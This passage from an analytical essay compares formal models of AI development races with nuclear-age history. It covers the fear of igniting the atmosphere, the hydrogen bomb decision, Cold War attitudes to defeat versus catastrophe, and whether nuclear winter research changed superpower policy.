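In the earlier example, North has a lead of 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and luck plays no part. Without a clause, North takes precautions of 0.6, so the race is worth 0.6 to North and 0.3 to South. If both agree that the winner will give 53 per cent of the prize to causes they value 60 per cent as much as keeping the money, effective enmity falls to 0.3, which is low enough for North to take complete precautions. The race is then worth 0.79 to North and 0.55 to South, so North is better off even though it gives up more than half the prize.

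Sharing has the same effect in Tan's model. If the loser receives a quarter of the prize, the prize has to be twice as large before either side rushes to deploy, and an even split removes the reason to go first.

### Three kinds of information

None of these models deals directly with uncertainty about how much a rival hates losing, but the version with luck can be used to illustrate its effect. Suppose two evenly matched states each have an enmity of 0.5, and *m* is 6. If both know this, each takes precautions of 0.67. Now suppose each state wrongly believes that its rival's enmity is 1 and that the rival correctly puts the state's own enmity at 0.5. Each then expects a reckless opponent and lowers its precautions to about 0.49. The risk of disaster rises from 33 to 51 per cent, although neither state is more hostile.

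The race is safer when each side underestimates the other's enmity. If both have an enmity of 1 but each thinks the other's is 0.5, they take precautions of about 0.42, compared with 0.33 if they knew the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related effect when they assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

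| What rivals learn | When it lowers the risk | When it raises the risk | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | The gap is wide, or luck matters a lot | The gap is narrow and luck matters little | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| How dangerous the technology is | The agreed danger outweighs the gain from racing, and each side trusts the other to hold back | Each side concludes that the other's project is the more dangerous one, or a partial safety gain ends their caution | Abraham and colleagues; Tan; Stafford and colleagues |
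| How much the other side hates losing | The rival is less hostile than it seemed | The rival is more hostile than it seemed | Calculated from Emery-Xu and colleagues |

The most robust result is that higher enmity never makes a race safer when stopping isn't an option. It holds in models with and without luck, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, where states can wait and learn. It is also broadly true across the models that more competitors usually mean more danger and that sharing the prize reduces it. The models differ on whether close races are the most dangerous and whether rivals should know who is ahead.

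Enmity above 1 is almost unexplored. Stafford and colleagues explicitly assume that both sides would prefer the other's victory to a shared disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider enmity only up to 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, but calls this unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If the formula for level rivals is extended beyond 1, with *m* at 6, precautions fall from 0.33 at an enmity of 1 to 0.17 at an enmity of 2. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the risk with public information stopped rising once enmity passed 1.

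Nobody has calibrated any of these models to real states. The percentages come from values researchers chose for illustration, and the historical cases were picked to fit the theory, so they don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, so even a government that accepted their model couldn't easily tell which side of the crossing point it was on.

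## How did leaders and publics choose between defeat and catastrophe in the nuclear age?

The nuclear age provides some evidence, which formal models can't, of how people behave when they have to weigh defeat against mass destruction. Physicists, heads of government and ordinary voters all faced some version of this choice, and many put their reasons on record.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

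In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that it might destroy the world. The bomb would get its energy by splitting heavy atoms, but its heat might also make light atoms fuse, releasing more energy. If nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans began to fuse, each reaction would heat the material around it, and the fusion might spread until the whole atmosphere burned.

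J. Robert Oppenheimer privately took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist then supervising the research. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates their conversation to July 1943, but most histories put it a year earlier. Compton described it to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his verdict: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. Buck also reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

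That limit implies very low enmity. Suppose stopping would have handed Germany a safe victory, and continuing gave the Allies a 60 per cent chance of winning. Someone who would stop at a risk of three in a million must then have an enmity of about 0.000005, meaning they think the end of mankind is about 200,000 times as bad as losing to the Nazis. A person who counts all future generations could believe that. But Compton may have meant the figure only as a number too small to worry about, and his remark about slavery, taken literally, rules out even that much risk.

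His rule also doesn't account for a possible German bomb. If an American bomb would have ignited the air, a German one would have too. Stopping the American project would have protected the world only if the Germans failed to build a bomb, or noticed the same danger and stopped too.

Physicists tested whether the air could burn by comparing the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the fire goes out. Three Manhattan Project scientists concluded in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test, that the losses always exceed the gains. The margin was only about 1.6 to 1 at the most dangerous temperature, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The scientists still recommended more research, because the argument was complicated and had little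 experimental support.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected the story of a three-in-a-million chance, writing in 1976 that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. In a 1991 interview, which the Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes, he said that the calculations had "put the question really at rest". If Bethe was right, the figure in Buck's article cannot have come from the calculations, and Compton or Buck may have misremembered or misunderstood them.

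However, a physicist who calls something impossible can still be mistaken. In a mailing-list post about the ignition question, Clark (2001) recalls the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose designers expected about five megatons and got more than 15. The main danger in 1945 was probably that physicists had made a similar mistake.

Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was a question of fact, and the physicists largely settled it by calculation. They seem to have agreed that burning the atmosphere would be worse than losing the war, so a bad result should have stopped them. The result was reassuring, so nobody had to show that they would give up the bomb. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation of the risk from superintelligence.

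### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Edward Teller and other American scientists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to start fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build it.

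The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, thought that an effort to build the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. The bomb would probably be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. Its power would be limited only by the size of the aircraft or ship carrying it, because designers could always add more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. None of the members at the meeting supported an all-out effort to build it.

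Six of them wanted an unconditional promise not to build the Super, which they thought might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in a pledge. They expected existing instruments to detect a test by any country that cheated, and they thought the American stock of atomic bombs was large enough for retaliation. They were close to proposing a verified mutual halt, although the instruments could detect only tests, which come late in development.

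The majority also answered the argument that the Soviets might succeed in building a Super. It argued that an American project wouldn't deter them from trying, and that if they used a Super against the United States, ordinary atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. In terms of the race models, the committee was denying that coming second would be a disaster.

According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the Soviets would not hesitate to develop the hydrogen bomb and might exploit American restraint as weakness. Other supporters of building the bomb argued that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best and would amount to surrender at worst.

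Truman met his advisers on 31 January 1950 and, by the usual account, asked them only whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he announced that day that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to the New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March. He had complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had little doubt about what he would decide.

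His question was factual, but the answer could settle the matter only for someone who already thought a Soviet monopoly on the weapon was intolerable. The General Advisory Committee accepted that the Soviets might succeed and still opposed the project, so better intelligence about Soviet physics would not have ended the dispute. The two sides disagreed partly about whether atomic bombs were enough to deter a country with hydrogen bombs, and partly about whether it was ever right to build a weapon whose main use was killing civilians.

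They also agreed that the bomb would probably work, but Teller saw this as a reason to hurry and the committee's majority saw it as a reason to stop. The majority thought mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon was feasible. They feared a bomb that worked as designed, whereas the physicists of 1942 had feared that theirs would do something they didn't intend.

The committee underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build the weapon. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have it within a decade, but they tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American one. That test doesn't show whether a pledge would have failed, because Truman never offered one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick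 or a sign of weakness. His testimony is the best evidence against unilateral restraint in this case, but it is weaker evidence against an agreement that each side could check.

### Mao on losing half of mankind

In a speech to communist parties in Moscow on 18 November 1957, Mao Zedong estimated that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half (Mao, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). Even half "would not be that bad", he said, because imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within 50 to 100 years. The transcript records laughter at his jokes about the French army and the American space programme, but no reaction to this passage.

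Mao was describing the worst case if the other side attacked, not proposing a war. He called the prospect of war very scary and wanted 15 years of peace. He expected that the other side wouldn't dare to attack once the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in steel production and China had overtaken Britain.

His argument depended on some people surviving a war, because if everyone died there would be no socialist world to make up for the losses. He said that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was more pessimistic than he was about survival. Recovery in 50 to 100 years requires population growth of only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent a year, which was slower than actual growth at the time, but it assumes that the survivors could feed themselves. Research on nuclear winter later cast doubt on that assumption. Better forecasts would not have removed the whole disagreement, because many people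 would think no political system was worth 1.35 billion deaths.

Five years later, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told Czechoslovak leaders that the crisis had refuted the Chinese position, according to Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). The Chinese called imperialism a "paper tiger", but he said it was a tiger that could bite and that war with it was avoidable.

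### Castro's letter and Khrushchev's answer

Fidel Castro had gone further than Mao. On 26 October 1962, he expected the United States to attack Cuba within 72 hours, probably from the air but possibly with a full invasion. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, he told Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union must never allow them to strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". In the Russian archive's version, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), he asks only that the Soviets consider eliminating the danger.

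Khrushchev read Castro's letter as proposing a nuclear first strike. In his reply of 30 October, published in Castro and Khrushchev's *Cuban Missile Crisis* letters (1962), he called the idea wrong and warned that Cuba would have been the first to burn. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote. He was harsher in private, telling the Czechoslovak delegation that the letter had left him "completely aghast" and that Castro clearly had no idea what thermonuclear war was. In his *Notes* (1962) for the reply, Khrushchev attributed the suggestion to desperation.

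Castro's reasoning could have been rational. If an invasion was bound to lead to an American nuclear strike, holding back would not prevent a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union might as well strike first. The same logic applies to a race in which both choices are equally dangerous. Khrushchev rejected Castro's factual premises. He argued that a first strike could not disarm the United States because some of its missiles were hidden underground or on submarines. He also thought war was avoidable because the Americans would promise not to invade Cuba if he removed his missiles.

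Ignorance of the danger does not fully explain Castro's position. He answered on 31 October that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them and had still not asked for the missiles to be withdrawn. He added that he had meant a response to an American attack, not an unprovoked strike. Part of the disagreement was therefore about values, or at least about what a small country facing invasion had left to lose.

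Khrushchev was hardly friendly to the United States. In the same letter, he predicted that communism would triumph worldwide. He also agreed with Castro that the Americans couldn't be trusted, and admitted to the Czechoslovaks that his own foreign minister had lied to the Americans about the missiles. But he thought distrust was a poor reason for war, and joked that by Castro's logic a socialist child would have to attack the imperialists almost at birth. The deal didn't depend on trust alone, because although Castro refused to allow inspections on Cuban soil, American aircraft could photograph the missile sites as Soviet crews took them apart.

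These accounts flatter Khrushchev, who had caused the crisis by sending the missiles and was defending to his allies his decision to retreat. But they show that a leader can badly want to defeat a rival and still refuse to risk destruction to do it.

### What voters told pollsters

Pollsters asked ordinary citizens, who never had to make this choice, to imagine it. Time reported the British figures below during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The American figure from that year comes from Cold War Civil Defense's *Better Dead Than Red*, which doesn't name the pollster or quote the question. The other two American polls come from Gallup's *Atomic Anxiety* and a later Gallup article on how safe Americans felt.

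| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1951 | Should the United States drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia? | Yes: 67%; only if attacked with one: 20% |
| United States, 1961 | Nuclear war or communism? (exact wording unknown) | Nuclear war: 82% |
| Britain, Berlin crisis | "Would you rather be Red than dead?" | Red: 31%; nuclear war: 21%; no answer: 48% |
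| United States, after the Cuban crisis | What are your own chances of living through an all-out nuclear war? | Very good: 5%; 50-50: 37%; poor: 52% |

Answers in the two countries differed sharply, though the questions may not have been the same. Time called the British question loaded, and nearly half of those asked wouldn't answer it. About 60 per cent of those who did answer chose communism.

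Different expectations of survival probably don't explain the gap. Only 3 per cent of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through a nuclear war, and few Americans were confident either. If American opinion stayed about the same between 1961 and the poll after the Cuban crisis, at least 34 per cent of Americans would have chosen war while rating their own chances as poor, because the two groups, at 82 and 52 per cent, add up to 134 per cent. The British may have been thinking about what the war would be for, since only one in eight considered Berlin worth a nuclear war.

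None of these polls shows that people preferred human extinction to communist rule. In 1961, someone could expect to die in a nuclear war and still assume that others would survive it in a free country. The choice was also hypothetical, and an American who chose communism might have worried about seeming disloyal. To separate respondents' beliefs about the death toll from their values, pollsters would have had to specify how many people would die and vary the number.

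### An experiment with stated death tolls

In July 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans about a modern version of the decision to bomb Hiroshima (Stanford News, 2017). In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would result in 20,000 American deaths, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

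Some respondents read that the nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, others that it would kill 2 million, and a third group that conventional bombing would kill 100,000. War on the Rocks reports that when the attack would kill 100,000, respondents preferred it to the invasion, whether it was nuclear or conventional. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, almost half still preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 2 million. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, whichever death toll they had read.

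Sagan and Valentino concluded in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that most Americans had no moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. Everyone in a survey group read the same numbers, so its members probably disagreed mostly about values, although some may have doubted that the bomb would end the war. When the stated civilian deaths were 20 times higher, fewer people made the strike their first choice, but about as many approved of it.

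The experiment is more useful as evidence of how respondents weigh foreign deaths against American ones than as a test of "Better dead than Red", because defeat wasn't one of the options and nearly all the people at risk were foreigners. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he was disturbed by the ratio of one American soldier to 100 Iranian civilians. Someone who applied that ratio to all foreigners would consider the death of everyone on earth only about 23 per cent worse than the death of every American. Probably few respondents would go that far, because some of them may have wanted revenge on Iran for attacking first in the scenario, and they would have no such motive towards people in neutral countries.

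## Did nuclear winter research change superpower policy?

Americans who approved of bombing an Iranian city in Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's survey could assume that the harm would stay in Iran. In 1983, five American scientists calculated that smoke from cities burned in a larger attack could block sunlight and destroy harvests across the Northern Hemisphere, including the attacker's own, even if the victim never fired back. Soviet scientists soon reported similar results. If agreement about a shared danger is enough to change what rivals do, these findings should have changed American and Soviet policy.

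### Smoke, darkness and cold

A nuclear explosion above a city starts fires over a wide area, and burning buildings and fuel give off black, oily smoke. Rain soon washes out the smoke that stays low, but strong fires can push soot into the stratosphere, a dry upper layer of the atmosphere where it may remain for a year or more. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it but leaves the ground so dark and cold that crops fail.

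Even a little cooling can do serious damage. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) pointed out that the eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet Europeans and Americans remembered 1816 as the year without a summer. He also explained that hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had produced no such effect because governments had spread them over many years and held them in deserts, tundra and coral atolls, where there was little to burn.

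Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982, and in *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) estimated its effect on the climate. Their paper is usually called TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. In many of their simulated wars, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. The table shows four of the scenarios that Sagan described. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

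| Imagined war | Megatons | Explosions | Explosive power used on cities and industry | Predicted effect in the Northern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Daylight at a few per cent of normal |
| Military targets only, with no fires | 3,000 | 2,250 | None | Cooling of roughly 10°C, as in an ice age |
| Attack on 100 cities | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Daylight at a few per cent of normal |
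| Largest war, with pessimistic assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Daylight at 0.1 per cent of normal, too dark for photosynthesis |

The result for the attack on 100 cities was the most surprising, because the attack used less than 1 per cent of the world's nuclear explosive power. But part of that result came from assuming that the fires would produce more smoke. The team assumed that 3.3 per cent of the material burned in city centres would rise as smoke in this scenario, compared with 1.1 per cent in the main one.

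The TTAPS model was also one-dimensional. It simulated the smoke's movement up and down but not the winds that would carry it sideways. Sagan estimated that including those winds might reduce a 40°C drop in temperature to a 30°C drop.

Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran a crude three-dimensional model in the same year. Forty days after the simulated war, temperatures had fallen by 15 to more than 40°C over much of the globe. This was weaker support than it seemed, because Soviet research on the subject relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), an assessment by several American intelligence agencies. For a test of shared beliefs, though, whether both sides held a belief matters more than where it came from.

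In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of America's National Center for Atmospheric Research, published milder results in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included the warmth of the oceans and allowed rain to remove more of the smoke. It produced summer cooling of about 12°C in the northern mid-latitudes, lasting weeks instead of months, and much less cooling in winter. They considered human extinction extremely unlikely, but still expected weather changes that could ruin harvests. Some people began to call this a "nuclear autumn".

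### Ruin without retaliation

Before 1983, a general could imagine winning a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's missiles on the ground. Sagan estimated that such a strike would need 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, probably enough to cause a climatic catastrophe even without retaliation. The wind might carry the smoke to the attacker's own country in ten days.

Suppose a leader in a crisis thinks a surprise attack has a 50 per cent chance of disarming the enemy and will otherwise end in ruin. On the scale used throughout, attacking is worth 0.5. If the leader values waiting at only 0.3, because the crisis seems likely to end badly, attacking is the better choice. Now suppose there is also a chance *w* that the smoke ruins the attacker after a successful strike. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × (1 − *w*), which is less than 0.3 if *w* is above 40 per cent. A scientific estimate that *w* is above this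 level could therefore prevent a war without changing anyone's values.

However, it would make no difference to a leader who gave the attack only a 20 per cent chance of success, because that leader would have waited anyway. It also would not stop a leader who considered waiting as bad as ruin, because that leader would attack at any *w* below 1.

Nuclear winter resembles an AI disaster more closely than ordinary retaliation does. Smoke from a nuclear attack, like a misaligned AI system, could harm whoever released it even if the enemy chose not to retaliate. The comparison is weaker in that countries can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as someone builds it. A government could accept every result in the TTAPS paper and still keep its arsenal because it believed that making war more terrible also made it less likely.

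### Fewer warheads or cleaner ones?

Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads (those designed to strike an enemy's homeland). The superpowers had about 18,000. He called for cutting them by more than 90 per cent. He thought the remaining weapons could still deter an attack, since governments in the 1950s and 1960s had considered about a thousand enough to destroy either superpower.

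Sagan had moral reasons as well as scientific ones. Some people had argued that killing everyone on earth was only about ten times as bad as killing several hundred million. Sagan also counted the people who would never be born, perhaps 500 trillion over ten million years, and concluded that extinction was a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Someone could accept his climate forecast but reject that comparison.

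President Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger (1985), drew different conclusions in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, a report that Congress had demanded. He accepted the general account of how smoke might cool the earth, but thought nobody could predict by how much. Researchers working for his department had estimated that fires outside cities would produce less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. Weinberger thought the evidence left both months of freezing weather and no lasting effect possible.

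He then argued that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for the administration's existing policies. Its new weapons were more accurate, so they could destroy their targets with smaller explosions and probably fewer fires. A freeze on new weapons would stop this trend. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight, might reduce the climatic danger more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

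Weinberger acknowledged that these policies were older than the research, which makes his argument look like a rationalisation. But he was right that American scientists' fears could not deter a Soviet attack unless Soviet leaders shared them. His case for missile defence was weaker, because Sagan had already noted that even optimistic experts expected 5 to 30 per cent of warheads to get through. If the two countries fired all 18,000 warheads, between 900 and 5,400 would explode, which is within or above the range of Sagan's threshold.

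Uncertainty was also a poor reason to leave policy unchanged. For the leader in the crisis example, a 50 per cent chance of a severe winter is enough to rule out an attack. Some of the Pentagon's advisers thought it should reconsider its plans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a consulting firm warned in 1985 that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival.

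The influential American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued more ambitiously for accurate weapons in "Between an Unfree World and None", a 1985 article in *Foreign Affairs*. The title refers to the choice between surrender and annihilation. Wohlstetter thought that threats to destroy cities were hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, and that the prospect of nuclear winter made them even less credible. He wanted the West to have precise weapons, many of them non-nuclear, that could defeat an attack without destroying the society they were supposed to protect. If such weapons gave leaders a third choice, he did not need to decide whether defeat was worse than catastrophe.

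Sagan had anticipated a problem with this solution. Small, accurate warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding would produce little smoke, so they would be ideal for a first strike without causing a nuclear winter. A limited war also requires the enemy's cooperation, but the CIA assessment described a Soviet strategy of pre-emption and massive strikes, and planners who doubted that anyone could control escalation.

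Sagan and Wohlstetter could therefore agree that a large nuclear war might ruin the attacker and still recommend very different arsenals. Others took nuclear winter as support for what they already thought. Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* observes that people who already regarded nuclear war as a global cataclysm saw nuclear winter as proof.

### Research and propaganda in Moscow

In December 1984, American intelligence analysts did not expect the research to change Soviet weapons policy, partly because the evidence was not yet convincing but mainly because Soviet leaders could see no response to it in American weapons programmes. Three months later, Weinberger complained that if the Soviet government thought nuclear winter should affect its own strategy, it had hidden that view. If the analysts were right, each side was looking to the other for a sign that the danger warranted action.

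Johns Hopkins APL (2023), an American laboratory that does defence research, examined why the United States still leaves nuclear winter out of its strategy. One explanation was that a single country can do little by itself to reduce its consequences. The other was that the side believed to be more worried may be at a disadvantage in a crisis because its rival might expect it to back down. Two governments could therefore privately accept the same risk estimate and both have an incentive to seem unconcerned.

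In public, Soviet officials seemed concerned and described nuclear winter as certain and severe, while Soviet scientists privately admitted that substantial uncertainties remained. The CIA assessment described a large, well-coordinated Soviet campaign to persuade Western scientists, and through them Western voters, that the American arsenal was already too big. Goure (1985) made a similar charge in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency that used only published Soviet sources.

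A stronger version of this charge holds that Soviet intelligence invented the theory. Ridley, a British commentator, repeats the defector Sergei Tretyakov's claim that Soviet scientists knew the theory was ridiculous but the KGB spread it to frighten the West. This is hard to reconcile with the American origins of the Soviet models. American weapons scientists also took the idea seriously. According to the National Security Archive, a 1983 study at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that a nuclear exchange could dramatically affect atmospheric temperatures. The Soviet government certainly used the science as propaganda, but that doesn't affect whether the science was correct.

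Soviet officials were much less eager to discuss nuclear winter at home. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing research by the historian Paul Rubinson, describes how they kept the possibility from the public. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group in Moscow, organised demonstrations to publicise it, and the authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". They evidently worried that people would use the argument against Soviet missiles as well as American ones.

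### Gorbachev's testimony

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In a 2000 interview, he recalled that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to life on earth, and that knowing this had been a strong stimulus to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that he remembered Gorbachev testifying that the research had made him more concerned about nuclear war and the arms race.

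The size of the arsenals gives a rough check on this claim. The table's American figures come from declassified records, while the Soviet ones are outside estimates, and other estimates put the Soviet peak in 1986 several thousand higher.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 23,000 | 36,000 | Publication of TTAPS |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | Chernobyl accident; Reykjavik summit |
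| 1987 | 24,000 | 38,000 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1991 | 19,000 | 29,000 | START treaty on long-range weapons |

The Soviet arsenal kept growing for about three years after the warning, and the American one hardly changed until the end of the decade. A delay is unsurprising because governments order weapons years in advance. By 2017, the two countries had fewer than 15,000 warheads between them, down from more than 60,000 in 1985 (*The Atomic Origins of Climate Science*, 2017).

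The treaties provide better evidence about motives. Negotiators who mainly wanted to make nuclear winter impossible would have had to cut arsenals much further than they did. The 1987 treaty abolished land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but did not limit the long-range weapons that made up most of Sagan's threshold calculation. The START treaty of July 1991 allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, for a combined total of 12,000, six times the upper end of Sagan's range. Even the New START treaty of 2010 allowed 1,550 each, or 3,100 together.

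Retro Report recounts that researchers had also begun to soften the gravest predictions before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the 1987 agreement, the earlier of the two treaties. If arms cuts had depended closely on the estimated danger, the milder estimates should have weakened the case for cuts.

Gorbachev's proposals are more consistent with his testimony than the treaties are. In January 1986, he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. At Reykjavik that October, he and Reagan discussed eliminating them, but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defence to the laboratory. The research may have influenced his goals more than the agreements he could negotiate.

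### Other reasons to disarm

Historians have proposed several other reasons for the change in Soviet policy, and all of them could have influenced Gorbachev. Heavy military spending was slowing the Soviet economy, so he had reason to want cuts regardless of the climate models' results. His account of being moved by science is also more flattering than one in which a lack of money forced him to make cuts.

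The change of leader matters more for the question of shared estimates. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister under Gorbachev's predecessors, had reportedly received a briefing on nuclear winter by the end of 1984, so the old leadership knew of the same research but showed no visible response. Gorbachev may have responded differently because he was already looking for a way out of the arms race.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 also affected Gorbachev, who wrote 20 years later that it had made the consequences of a nuclear bomb much easier to imagine. But it cannot explain his proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, which he had made three months before the accident. Public protest could well explain the 1987 treaty, which removed the missiles whose arrival had brought huge crowds onto Western European streets. It explains less about the later cuts in long-range weapons.

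Protest and science are difficult to separate. Martin, in *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (1988), argues that the revival of the peace movement in the early 1980s helped create the conditions in which scientists discovered nuclear winter. Editors commissioned Crutzen's article on the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. Protesters in turn used the results, so the research could have affected leaders through public opinion even if those leaders never read it.

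Lawrence Badash, who wrote the most comprehensive history of the controversy, concluded that nuclear winter was scientifically plausible but did little to shape policy, and argued that the Reagan administration had taken over the idea to promote deterrence and missile defence. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that the idea had more influence, especially in the Soviet Union. He finds that Congress largely ignored it while some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened, and he lists it as one of many causes of the end of the Cold War.

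The two verdicts are compatible, because Badash's fits what happened in Washington and Rubinson emphasises Moscow. Reagan took the possibility of nuclear winter seriously. In an interview that Retro Report quotes, he wondered what a whole nuclear exchange might do to the earth. He also used the possibility to support missile defence, the programme that helped to prevent agreement at Reykjavik.

### What scientists think now

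Research on nuclear winter largely died down after the 1980s, as Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) explains. It revived in 2007, when American climate scientists, including some of the original TTAPS team, used newer models to study smaller wars. In these models, sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher, so the cooling can last for years instead of months.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die of hunger after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of the deaths would be in countries that had taken no part in the war. Brian Toon, another member of the TTAPS team, said in the announcement for a lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that explosions might kill hundreds of millions, while climatic change and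 social collapse could kill ten times as many.

Soot also damages the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports modelling by Zhihong Zhuo and her colleagues in which a relatively small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia.

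Not all scientists accept the largest estimates. In 2018, researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot reached the stratosphere than others had assumed. The result depends on how much there is to burn in a modern city, whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, and how much soot the rain removes in the first hours. An error in any of these affects the estimated number of deaths.

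In 2021 Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It considers four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, and follows the effects from fires and smoke to climate, ecosystems and the economy. The review did not end the argument, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided. After more than 40 years, they agree much more on the mechanism than on the numbers.

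### The nuclear states and the UN panel

In 1988, the United Nations accepted a study of the climatic effects of nuclear war without dissent, according to Malone's *Nuclear Winter*. The nuclear-armed states were less supportive when Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new study in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that 144 countries voted for the proposal in committee on 1 November and three voted against.

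| Position on the panel | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| In favour | China |
| Against | France, Russia and the United Kingdom |
| Abstained | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States |

France and Britain reportedly also tried to persuade other NATO members to vote against the panel. The attempt failed, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the members that supported the panel. The General Assembly created it that December. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, its task is to examine the physical and social consequences of nuclear war, locally and worldwide, from the first days to later decades. The Secretary-General announced its members in July 2025.

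In the UK government's *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, British diplomats did not dispute the danger but argued that governments had long known the facts and that another panel would add little. That may be partly true of the explosions, but it is a strange thing to say about the climatic effects, for which estimates range from modest cooling to the deaths of most of humanity. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence might also worry that an official estimate would give their critics a new argument.

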